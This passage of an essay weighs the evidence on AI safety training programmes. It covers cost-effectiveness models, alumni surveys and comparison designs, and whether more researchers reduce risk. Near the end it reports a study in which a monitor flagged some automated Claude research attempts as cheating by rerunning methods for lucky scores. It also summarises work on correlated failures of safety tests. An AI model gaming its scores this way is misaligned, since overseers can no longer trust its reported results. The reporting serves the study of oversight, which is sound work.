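| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
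| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for power aversion research | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The professional programmes have an advantage largely because they cost less per person. The social event cost about $15 per participant, while CAIS's figures imply that Atlas cost around $80,000 per participant. Professionals also do their research sooner, and many people at the social event were professors, each of whom is counted as ten scientists.

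The changes that CAIS assumed in what people research are very small. Before the Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants' work had an average relevance of 5.05. CAIS assumed that the competition would move 2% of their later research to trojans, which has a relevance of 10:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15.

The increase of 0.1, added up over many people and years, accounts for much of the programme's benefit. A change this small would be extremely difficult to detect in a real group of researchers.

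The table also gives averages, which don't show what additional donations would achieve. The social has the best average, but spending $1 million at that rate would mean holding about 190 socials, and CAIS expected further money for the social to achieve much less than money for workshops.

### Where the numbers came from

CAIS took costs and attendance for most of the programmes from recent runs, but nearly all its other inputs were judgements. It published a spreadsheet of its inputs, which it said came from surveys of people who ran programmes and from its own staff. Most of the assumptions followed "a short moment of thought", and CAIS then adjusted them for consistency. Atlas's organisers were too busy to help, so CAIS tried to err on the optimistic side for their programme. It acknowledged that asking organisers how participants' research had changed was unreliable, and recommended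 comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

The time discount is also a judgement. CAIS reasoned that new research subfields often grow exponentially, so an early researcher can influence many later ones. At a discount of 20% a year, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate would finish a PhD. But someone who thinks the best safety research needs more advanced AI systems might prefer later work. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year today would be worth only 0.23 years done eight years from now, and student programmes would look much better relative to professional ones.

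Several readers challenged the results. One asked how CAIS had chosen the weights for role and ability, and which inputs came from evidence and which from its own views. Others couldn't see how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The answer was that CAIS had imagined someone ten times as able as average working on a topic ten times as relevant, multiplied the two to get 100, then reduced this slightly for time and productivity. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found only values of 1.

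The most damaging objection was to the estimate for the social, an evening event. A reader who checked the code found about 312 expected participants, so CAIS's estimate works out at half a QARY each. CAIS had counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and it seems very unlikely that the average participant gained half a year of safety research. If the true change in their research was a hundredth of what CAIS assumed, the social would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than undergraduate stipends.

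CAIS said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate programmes. A reader asked whether this had changed which programmes it ran, and CAIS doesn't seem to have answered publicly. MATS and ARENA report jobs, skills and publications rather than QARYs. The model is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but its ranking is too sensitive to those assumptions to guide a donation.

### How many researchers does AI Safety Camp produce?

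AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have. Arb looked at what participants went on to do. It disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp, and the organisers could comment before publication.

Arb surveyed alumni and received 24 replies, just under 10% of the 249 alumni it counted. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

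Arb also looked up 101 attendees of three online camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. Of these, 21 had published AI research since the camp and none before it, not counting the camp project. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

| Method | People the camp may have converted | Share |
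|---|---|---|
| Survey, respondents only | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Survey, assuming no effect on anyone who didn't answer | 4 of 249 | 2% |
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| First publication, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% |

Arb's best guess was that the programme turned 5% to 10% of its participants into new researchers. With about 100 participants and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, that works out to $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Arb preferred the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. By comparison, it calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 to support someone for a year while they learned to do safety research.

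With only eight people, chance alone could produce this result for any true share from about 4% to 15%. There is also no comparison group. Arb recognised that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight would probably have published anyway. But counting papers misses people who went into policy or did unpublished work. Arb did not judge how good the new researchers' work was.

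Arb's estimate is still better evidence than CAIS's ranking, because it starts with people whose records anyone can check. Arb's researcher expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, but found several clear examples.

### Converting new researchers into QARYs

In the discussion that followed, Arb's researcher compared the camp with CAIS's programmes. If each new researcher does ten QARYs of work and costs $30,000, then

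10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million.

Arb's researcher thought the camp's result was close to CAIS's figure for MLSS, but the final figure for MLSS was 19. The camp's result is closer to the 340 for undergraduate stipends. If AI develops so quickly that only the next three years of research can affect the outcome, the camp's figure falls to 100.

A reply pointed out that the estimate of 333 was too high by CAIS's own rules. At a 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only about five years of present research, and ten years of work about 4.5, so nobody could do ten time-discounted years. CAIS also gives engineers a tenth of a scientist's weight. Arb's researcher assumed that half the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the rest, and reduced the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before they start would halve that to just under 40.

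But these corrections leave out the weight for relevance. If the camp's alumni work on topics that CAIS considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the first estimate rises to 3,333. Estimates for the same camp could therefore range from about 40 to more than 3,000 QARYs per $1 million, even if everyone agreed that a new researcher costs $30,000.

### What alumni surveys report

The larger programmes mostly report what their alumni do now. The latest figures differ in who answered and what counts as success.

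| Programme | Who the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni, 46% of those from its first four rounds | 78% in alignment work |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to answer | Most at AI safety organisations, exact share unclear |
| MATS, 2026 | Sample size and response rate not given | About 80% in AI safety or security |
| ARENA, June 2026 | All 26 people who finished | 6 with full-time jobs, all confirmed before the course |
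| BlueDot, 2026 | Sample size and response rate not given | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports enough about the 2024 MATS survey to show how much non-response could matter. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. Around 56 respondents said they worked on alignment, so the true share of alumni doing so was between 36%, if none of the 85 non-respondents did, and 90%, if all of them did.

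The 2025 survey is harder to interpret. MATS states in its summary that 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at safety organisations, but the table in the same analysis implies about 95%. The table also shows about 81% at leading AI companies, so many people must be in both groups unless the data are wrong. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

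MATS also gives two versions of its current claim. One announcement says that about 80% of all alumni work in AI safety or security, while another applies the 80% only to people who finished before 2025, who have had longer to find a job. A figure of this size has some independent support. One researcher looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that a similar share overall worked in the field, though the researcher decided who counted quickly and subjectively.

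ARENA had the best response rate, since everyone who finished its course in June 2026 answered its survey. It is unusually clear that it did not produce the six jobs, because the participants had all secured them before arriving. Six other people were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of spending five weeks in a building that houses several AI safety groups. After the previous course, ARENA reported that 24 participants were still applying for full-time safety work or planned to, but a survey on the last day can't show how those applications turned out.

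The course's effect on learning is easier to see. Participants' average rating of their own ability to evaluate language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. They estimated that studying the whole course on their own would have taken about 9.6 weeks, so it saved them about 4.6 weeks each. At $12,000 a place, each week saved cost about $2,600. One participant thought the main benefit was having enough structure and motivation to study the material at all, which this calculation leaves out. The ratings and time savings rest on participants' own estimates, and ARENA did not report a skills test at the end.

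BlueDot's 25% figure is the least informative, because BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it followed or how it found out what they went on to do. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual".

### Why a high placement rate can mean little

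Suppose a programme accepts 100 people and 80 later work in AI safety, a placement rate of 80%. The number of people the programme added to the field depends on how many of those 80 would have worked in AI safety anyway. If 60 would have, the programme added 20 people. If 75 would have, it added five.

Selective programmes choose people who are likely to succeed without them. MATS offered places to about 5% of its applicants in summer 2026. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants already worked in AI safety or had come from a fellowship. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part for no stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked an earlier group what they would have done that winter instead, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose it with a mentor, and 21% chose work at a technology company outside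 alignment. Respondents could choose more than one answer, but many clearly had another way into the field.

MATS reasonably replies that it mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. On CAIS's assumptions, a career that begins today is worth about five research years, and the same career beginning a year later is worth about four. Five people who each start a year early are therefore worth about as much as one person who would never have entered. If only the next three years matter, it takes three early starters to match that person. Getting people to start sooner can be valuable, but a programme that claims to do this should measure how much sooner they start, which a placement rate doesn't show.

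Several programmes can also count the same person. Of the 647 people in the nine fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If 100 people work in the field and 21 of them appear in two programmes' totals, adding the totals gives 121. If someone needed both programmes to enter the field, each could truthfully count the whole career, just as GiveWell and Giving What We Can could both count the same donation.

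A job also adds less to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that is true of half of the 20 people in the first example, the programme has added ten researchers per 100 places, not 80. At $27,000 a place, the cost per added researcher rises from about $34,000 to $270,000. The programme may still save employers time by finding good candidates, but it would have to survey employers, not alumni, to measure this.

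### Comparing people near the cut-off

A fairer test would compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected. In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with these applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, one published its full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a course began.

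The method works in other fields. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares applicants who barely got into public universities in Texas with those who barely missed. Applicants just above and below a cut-off have almost the same test scores, so later differences are probably due to admission. The typical applicant just above the cut-off was 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more than one just below it.

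AI safety programmes already have much of the data they would need to compare applicants just above and below the admission cutoff. They score applications, and a researcher can check online where people work 18 months later instead of surveying them. The scores also seem imprecise enough for applicants near the cutoff to be similar. MATS found that applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round.

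The cut-off has to affect who gets a place. In 2026, about 600 applicants to MATS reached its mentors, who almost never chose the lowest-scoring of them. People just above and just below the threshold for reaching mentors therefore had nearly the same chance of a place, and comparing them would show no effect even if MATS were excellent. A better comparison would use each mentor's own ranking or the roughly 63 people on the waiting list.

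A waiting list helps most if places open up for reasons unrelated to the applicants. When someone drops out because of a family illness, the person who takes the place and the next person on the list may be almost equally promising. ARENA has another possible comparison group, since eight of the 35 people it selected couldn't attend. But some of them may have stayed away because they had found a better job, and eight people are far too few for a reliable comparison.

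Small numbers are a problem for all these designs. To detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share working in the field, a study needs, by the formula used earlier for bed nets,

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 78 people in each group.

A study needs about 290 people in each group to detect a rise from 70% to 80%. To reach that number, ARENA would have to combine several courses, and smaller programmes would have to pool their data. Some applicants apply more than once. MATS asks people whether they have applied before, and its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares those who have with those who haven't. If people in the comparison group later join MATS or another fellowship, the two groups become more alike and the programme's effect looks smaller than it is.

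Another objection came from someone at ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety. They argued that a course of 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the effect on those three. The specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable. A study at the cut-off would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it couldn't settle whether the programme should exist.

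### Admitting people at random

Random admission would give the clearest estimate of a programme's effect. If a programme had 40 places left for 80 applicants whom it couldn't rank, it could choose 40 at random and follow both those it admitted and those it turned down. Two rounds would give it about 80 people in each group. It would still accept its strongest applicants as usual, so the result would again apply only to people near the cut-off.

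A MATS staff member argued that the drawbacks of randomising places would be too great. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and giving them weaker ones could waste the time of the field's best researchers. MATS's most important results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and the staff member expected human-level AI within a few years. These are good reasons not to randomise every place, but they don't rule out choosing at random between two applicants a mentor likes equally. They also don't apply to studying people MATS has already rejected, which wouldn't affect its mentors or fellows.

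If the programme can't reliably tell the 40th applicant from the 41st, its usual choice between them is partly luck too. With a draw, the programme would at least be open about that, though rejected applicants might think the draw unfair.

No AI safety programme seems to have published a study of either kind. ML4Good has come closer than most. After the audit appeared, it published an assessment with its response rate, its full cost per outcome and an attempt to allow for people who didn't answer. It also plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next course. Researchers have compared changes over time in people who attended effective altruism conferences and people who didn't, but without using the conferences' admission decisions.

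Funders may know more about a programme's effects than they publish. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's effects in detail several times without releasing the results. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and it is considering common standards. Standards would help most if they required programmes to choose their measures in advance and to have the outcomes judged by someone else who doesn't know who took part.

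In autumn 2026, MATS advertised for an analyst to track the careers of its fellows and study what causes their success. The analyst could begin by comparing fellows with the 63 people on last summer's waiting list.

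## Does training more people reduce the risk?

Adding ten researchers to AI safety lowers the risk only if they find jobs, their work is new and important, and an AI developer or a government uses it. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether trainees find jobs, but much less on what happens to their research.

### Are there jobs for them?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Some will attend more than one. The field probably has only a few thousand researchers, though nobody seems to have published a good count since 2023.

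The number of people trying to enter AI safety is growing faster than the number working in it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, the director of MATS reports that applications for its fellowships are growing 80% a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 25%. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants but only about twice as many researchers.

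A shortage of supervisors, rather than of money, often limits how many newcomers organisations can take on. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers. Many therefore hired only people who could work almost independently, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. If 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, the field has 300 junior places. Training another junior then mostly changes who gets those places, while training another supervisor adds three. The finding is more credible because MATS mainly trains juniors and so had little to gain from reporting it.

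Employers also struggle to fill non-research jobs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. For many jobs outside technical research, one to three years of relevant experience was enough. Grantmakers are scarce too, with only 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. Yet only about seven programmes train people for non-research careers, and they produce roughly 300 graduates a year.

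Non-research jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, but some field-builders say that five or fewer usually meet the basic requirements, which include knowing a lot about AI safety and being committed to it. One reader objected that a good manager could learn enough about the field in two or three weeks. Another pointed to the many people who have spent decades building environmental and labour movements. If these readers are right, employers could reduce the shortage by considering more outsiders. Kairos, which raised $50 million in 2026 for training and recruitment, has instead helped launch a residency for generalists.

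Some trainees create jobs by founding organisations. Marius Hobbhahn planned Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, while at MATS, and says Apollo would not exist without the programme. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. A programme that produces a few good founders could help the field even when employers have more junior applicants than they can hire.

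### Is the work new, and does it matter?

Hobbhahn was talking to a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles her impact. Bergal's team gave more than $150 million in 2025 to programmes that bring people into the field. In 2023 the team asked 329 people for the main influences on their careers, and 60% put a programme it had funded in their top four. That share is probably too high, because the team found some respondents through these programmes and the respondents knew who was asking.

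The survey supports the claim that training programmes change people's careers. But doubling the amount of work doubles the benefit only if the work is useful. A commenter on Bergal's post thought that most alignment research, like most work in any field, was useless, and that people in AI safety do more good by helping others understand the danger. On this view, a trainee who becomes a good communicator may achieve more than one who publishes ten papers.

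Some of the research isn't new. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how neural networks produce their answers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, university language researchers complain that trainees in this field often "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences and journals. Safety researchers have a reason to avoid academic publishing, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, but they then miss out on reviewers who might recognise an old idea.

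Training can also narrow the field's range of ideas. Fellows often work on their mentor's research agenda, and employers rely on recommendations from people they know. If a mentor trains four people who each train four more, 20 newcomers may be working on an idea before anyone knows whether it is good. Transformer reports that research in this close-knit community clusters around a few topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has cut back some of its work on it. His criticism and DeepMind's cutback are reasons to train people in more than one approach, though they don't show that the research was a mistake.

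In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic with long experience of grantmaking claimed that half the people finishing MATS couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. The director replied that this was wrong. He said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, and that MATS had accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, down from 33% in summer 2022. The critic answered that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were learning to look like good candidates.

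They were partly measuring different things. The director agreed that more and more mentors want someone who can run experiments well and care less whether that person understands the wider strategy. This can work, but the value of the training then depends on whether the mentor has chosen an important problem.

### Does anyone use the results?

AI companies usually separate the people who research safety methods from those who build them into products. According to MATS Research, a method that reduces harmful answers must not make a system worse at coding or following instructions, and only people inside the company can do the work of building it in. Companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. A fellow who invents a useful method outside a company therefore needs someone inside to adopt it. Training programmes publish counts of jobs and papers, but these don't show how often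 companies adopt fellows' methods.

Government work is even harder to track. One grantmaker cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that professional lobbyists often can't tell which of their actions reduced the risk. The review also found almost no public information on whom policy organisations need to hire.

Some field-builders think there are already more good ideas than people and political will to put them into practice. If they are right, someone who can get a law passed or a safety test adopted is worth more than another researcher. The claim is plausible, but some of the people making it were recruiting for a non-research programme.

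### Estimates in microdooms

Another approach is to skip these steps and guess what the whole field could achieve. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum did this using "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. He assumed that about 350 people worked in AI safety and tried three models, which he warned were very naive.

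| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 microdooms for one more person |
| Constant returns | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people would lower it by 10 points | 10 microdooms for one more person |
| Unequal researchers | The 350 have lowered it by 10 points, with 10% of them responsible for 90% of this | 286 microdooms on average, 31 for the median person |

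In the model with diminishing returns, n people lower the risk by about

R(n) = 20% × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000).

Each tenfold increase in the workforce lowers the risk by another four percentage points. Going from 10 to 100 people helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The effect of the 351st person is

20% × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 50 microdooms. The first 350 people together lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, which is about 290 microdooms each. The average is therefore almost six times the effect of one more person, because the earliest people to join did the most valuable work. With 3,500 people in the field, the average would be about 40 microdooms and one more person would add only 5.

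In the model with unequal researchers, the average contribution is nine times the median because a few people do most of the good. A programme that adds a typical researcher would therefore add much less than the average.

Suppose an extra researcher averts 5 microdooms over a ten-year career at $150,000 a year. Their salary would total $1.5 million, and training would add $270,000, the earlier illustrative cost of one extra researcher. This gives about $35 million per basis point, which is close to Sempere's median of $27 million, but both figures depend on a guess about how much the whole field can achieve. Training is only about 15% of the cost, so a programme that looks cheap may commit other donors to paying much more in salaries later.

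None of the three models allows an extra person to make things worse.

### How training could raise the risk

Someone who learns machine learning at a safety programme may later use it to make AI systems more powerful. According to one person at MATS, eight of its alumni work on safety for each one who works on capabilities. Suppose an alumnus who works on capabilities does k times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The effect of nine alumni is then

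8 − k,

measured in safety researchers, and MATS does more good than harm if k is less than 8. The person at MATS put k at about 0.01, or perhaps 0.1.

But this counts where alumni work, not what MATS changed. If six of the eight safety researchers would have joined the field anyway, and the ninth person would not otherwise have worked on AI, then MATS added only two safety researchers and would do net harm if k were more than 2. If k is close to 0.1, MATS still does much more good than harm. Someone who thinks a single talented engineer can bring dangerous AI noticeably closer might put k higher.

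The most serious objection to field-building is that concern about AI risk helped create the companies now building the most powerful systems. *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety* quotes a speaker who worries that talking about the danger contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. It also quotes the future head of Conjecture, an AI safety company, who in 2020 encouraged good engineers to consider working at both labs. If field-building is to blame for these companies, its effect so far could be strongly negative.

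Its defenders reply that anyone who counts the companies as a harm should also count the movement that warned about AI as a benefit. They add that AI now attracts so much money and talent for commercial reasons that a safety programme can hardly speed it up. Nobody can know when these companies would have appeared without the movement. But the second reply seems right for most training, because one more engineer is a tiny share of today's workforce.

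This argument is less convincing for programmes that train founders, since one company can have a large effect. The critic of MATS predicted that young people encouraged to start safety organisations would end up selling AI companies simulated tasks for training their systems. The director knew of two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The comparison is reassuring only if neither start-up becomes very influential.

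Bergal acknowledges other ways to do harm, such as misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential allies and giving power to people like Sam Bankman-Fried. She still thinks the field has done much more good than harm, and suggests judging each kind of programme separately.

### Do safety staff change AI companies?

Many alumni counted as safety researchers work for the AI companies that cause the concern. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against taking these jobs. In reply, 80,000 Hours said that working at an AI company, even in a role outside safety, can be the best next step for some people. The case for joining is strongest for work that outsiders can't do, such as fitting a safety method into a product without damaging the product.

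Training more safety researchers may not reduce the risk if they join an AI company, because the company decides which research to use and publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers then avoided projects they expected the company to block. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers. These accounts suggest that safety staff can lose influence, but they come from only two people and don't show how often staff persuade the company.

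The critic of MATS also claimed that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models despite Anthropic's larger investment in safety research, but he gave no test results. Even if he was right, Moonshot may have used methods that safety researchers elsewhere had published, in which case those researchers' work succeeded. Evidence about particular decisions would be more useful. If a company delays a release, for example, a donor would want to know whether its safety staff caused the delay and whether the people who would otherwise have held their jobs would have done the same.

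### When AI can do the research

Training people is worth less if AI's decisive developments are close, especially when the training takes a long time. If those developments are three years away, graduates who start work after one year have two years to contribute, but a five-year programme would produce no graduates in time.

A commenter on Bergal's post expected that about half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. She accepted that fast AI progress makes programmes for school students less valuable.

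In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI can already do some of this work, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in smaller AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose and test training methods, and share their results. The researchers didn't allow them to copy answers from a stronger model, and rejected methods that made the smaller models significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

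For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved results on a test that Claude had never seen. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost every set of simulated conversations and worked on larger models. They made the problems less common but did not eliminate them.

Chen and colleagues also took seven of the problems and paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of them. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five copies of Claude for 48 hours cost about $960 in usage fees, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the computers used to train the smaller models.

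The contest was uneven, as noted in the study. Claude could test and improve about 150 methods per problem, while the people submitted 30 ideas in total and couldn't revise them. If the quality of every method and idea were drawn independently from the same distribution, the best of Claude's 150 methods would still beat the best of about four human ideas on a given problem about 97% of the time. Claude would win on all seven problems about 82% of the time. The result therefore shows that AI can search through many ideas easily, but it is much weaker evidence that each of its ideas is better than a person's.

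Giving Claude a researcher's idea as a starting point didn't help either. This suggests that for problems with good tests, AI may no longer need a person to choose the method. But people had chosen the ten problems and the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to dangers nobody has learned to measure, or to failures that appear only after days of work.

Checking the results is also difficult. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. Most of these reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and confirmed the cheating, so it could have missed tricks that it didn't recognise as wrong.

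*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such shared mistakes could be catastrophic even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all depend on the same false assumption. Someone who wrongly assumes the errors are independent could confidently approve a dangerous system.

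In most research, later experiments expose such errors. With a sufficiently powerful AI system, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore think the hardest part is judging what the tests show and how far to trust them when taken together. People currently make most of these judgements, but they are often wrong too, so training more people helps only if they learn to judge well.

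Automation changes which training is worth paying for. Junior researchers who mainly run experiments on known problems are most at risk from it. Organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer such people within two to five years, and more people with the strategic judgement to direct AI systems. Senior engineers already get more from these systems than juniors, who often accept badly designed code without noticing the problem. But if employers stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get the experience they need to become senior.

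Policy work may be harder to automate, because a lobbyist needs relationships with officials as well as good arguments. An experienced civil servant could learn about AI in months, whereas a young AI researcher may need years of practice to learn how government works. If AI progresses quickly, a donor should probably prefer a programme that trains experienced civil servants.
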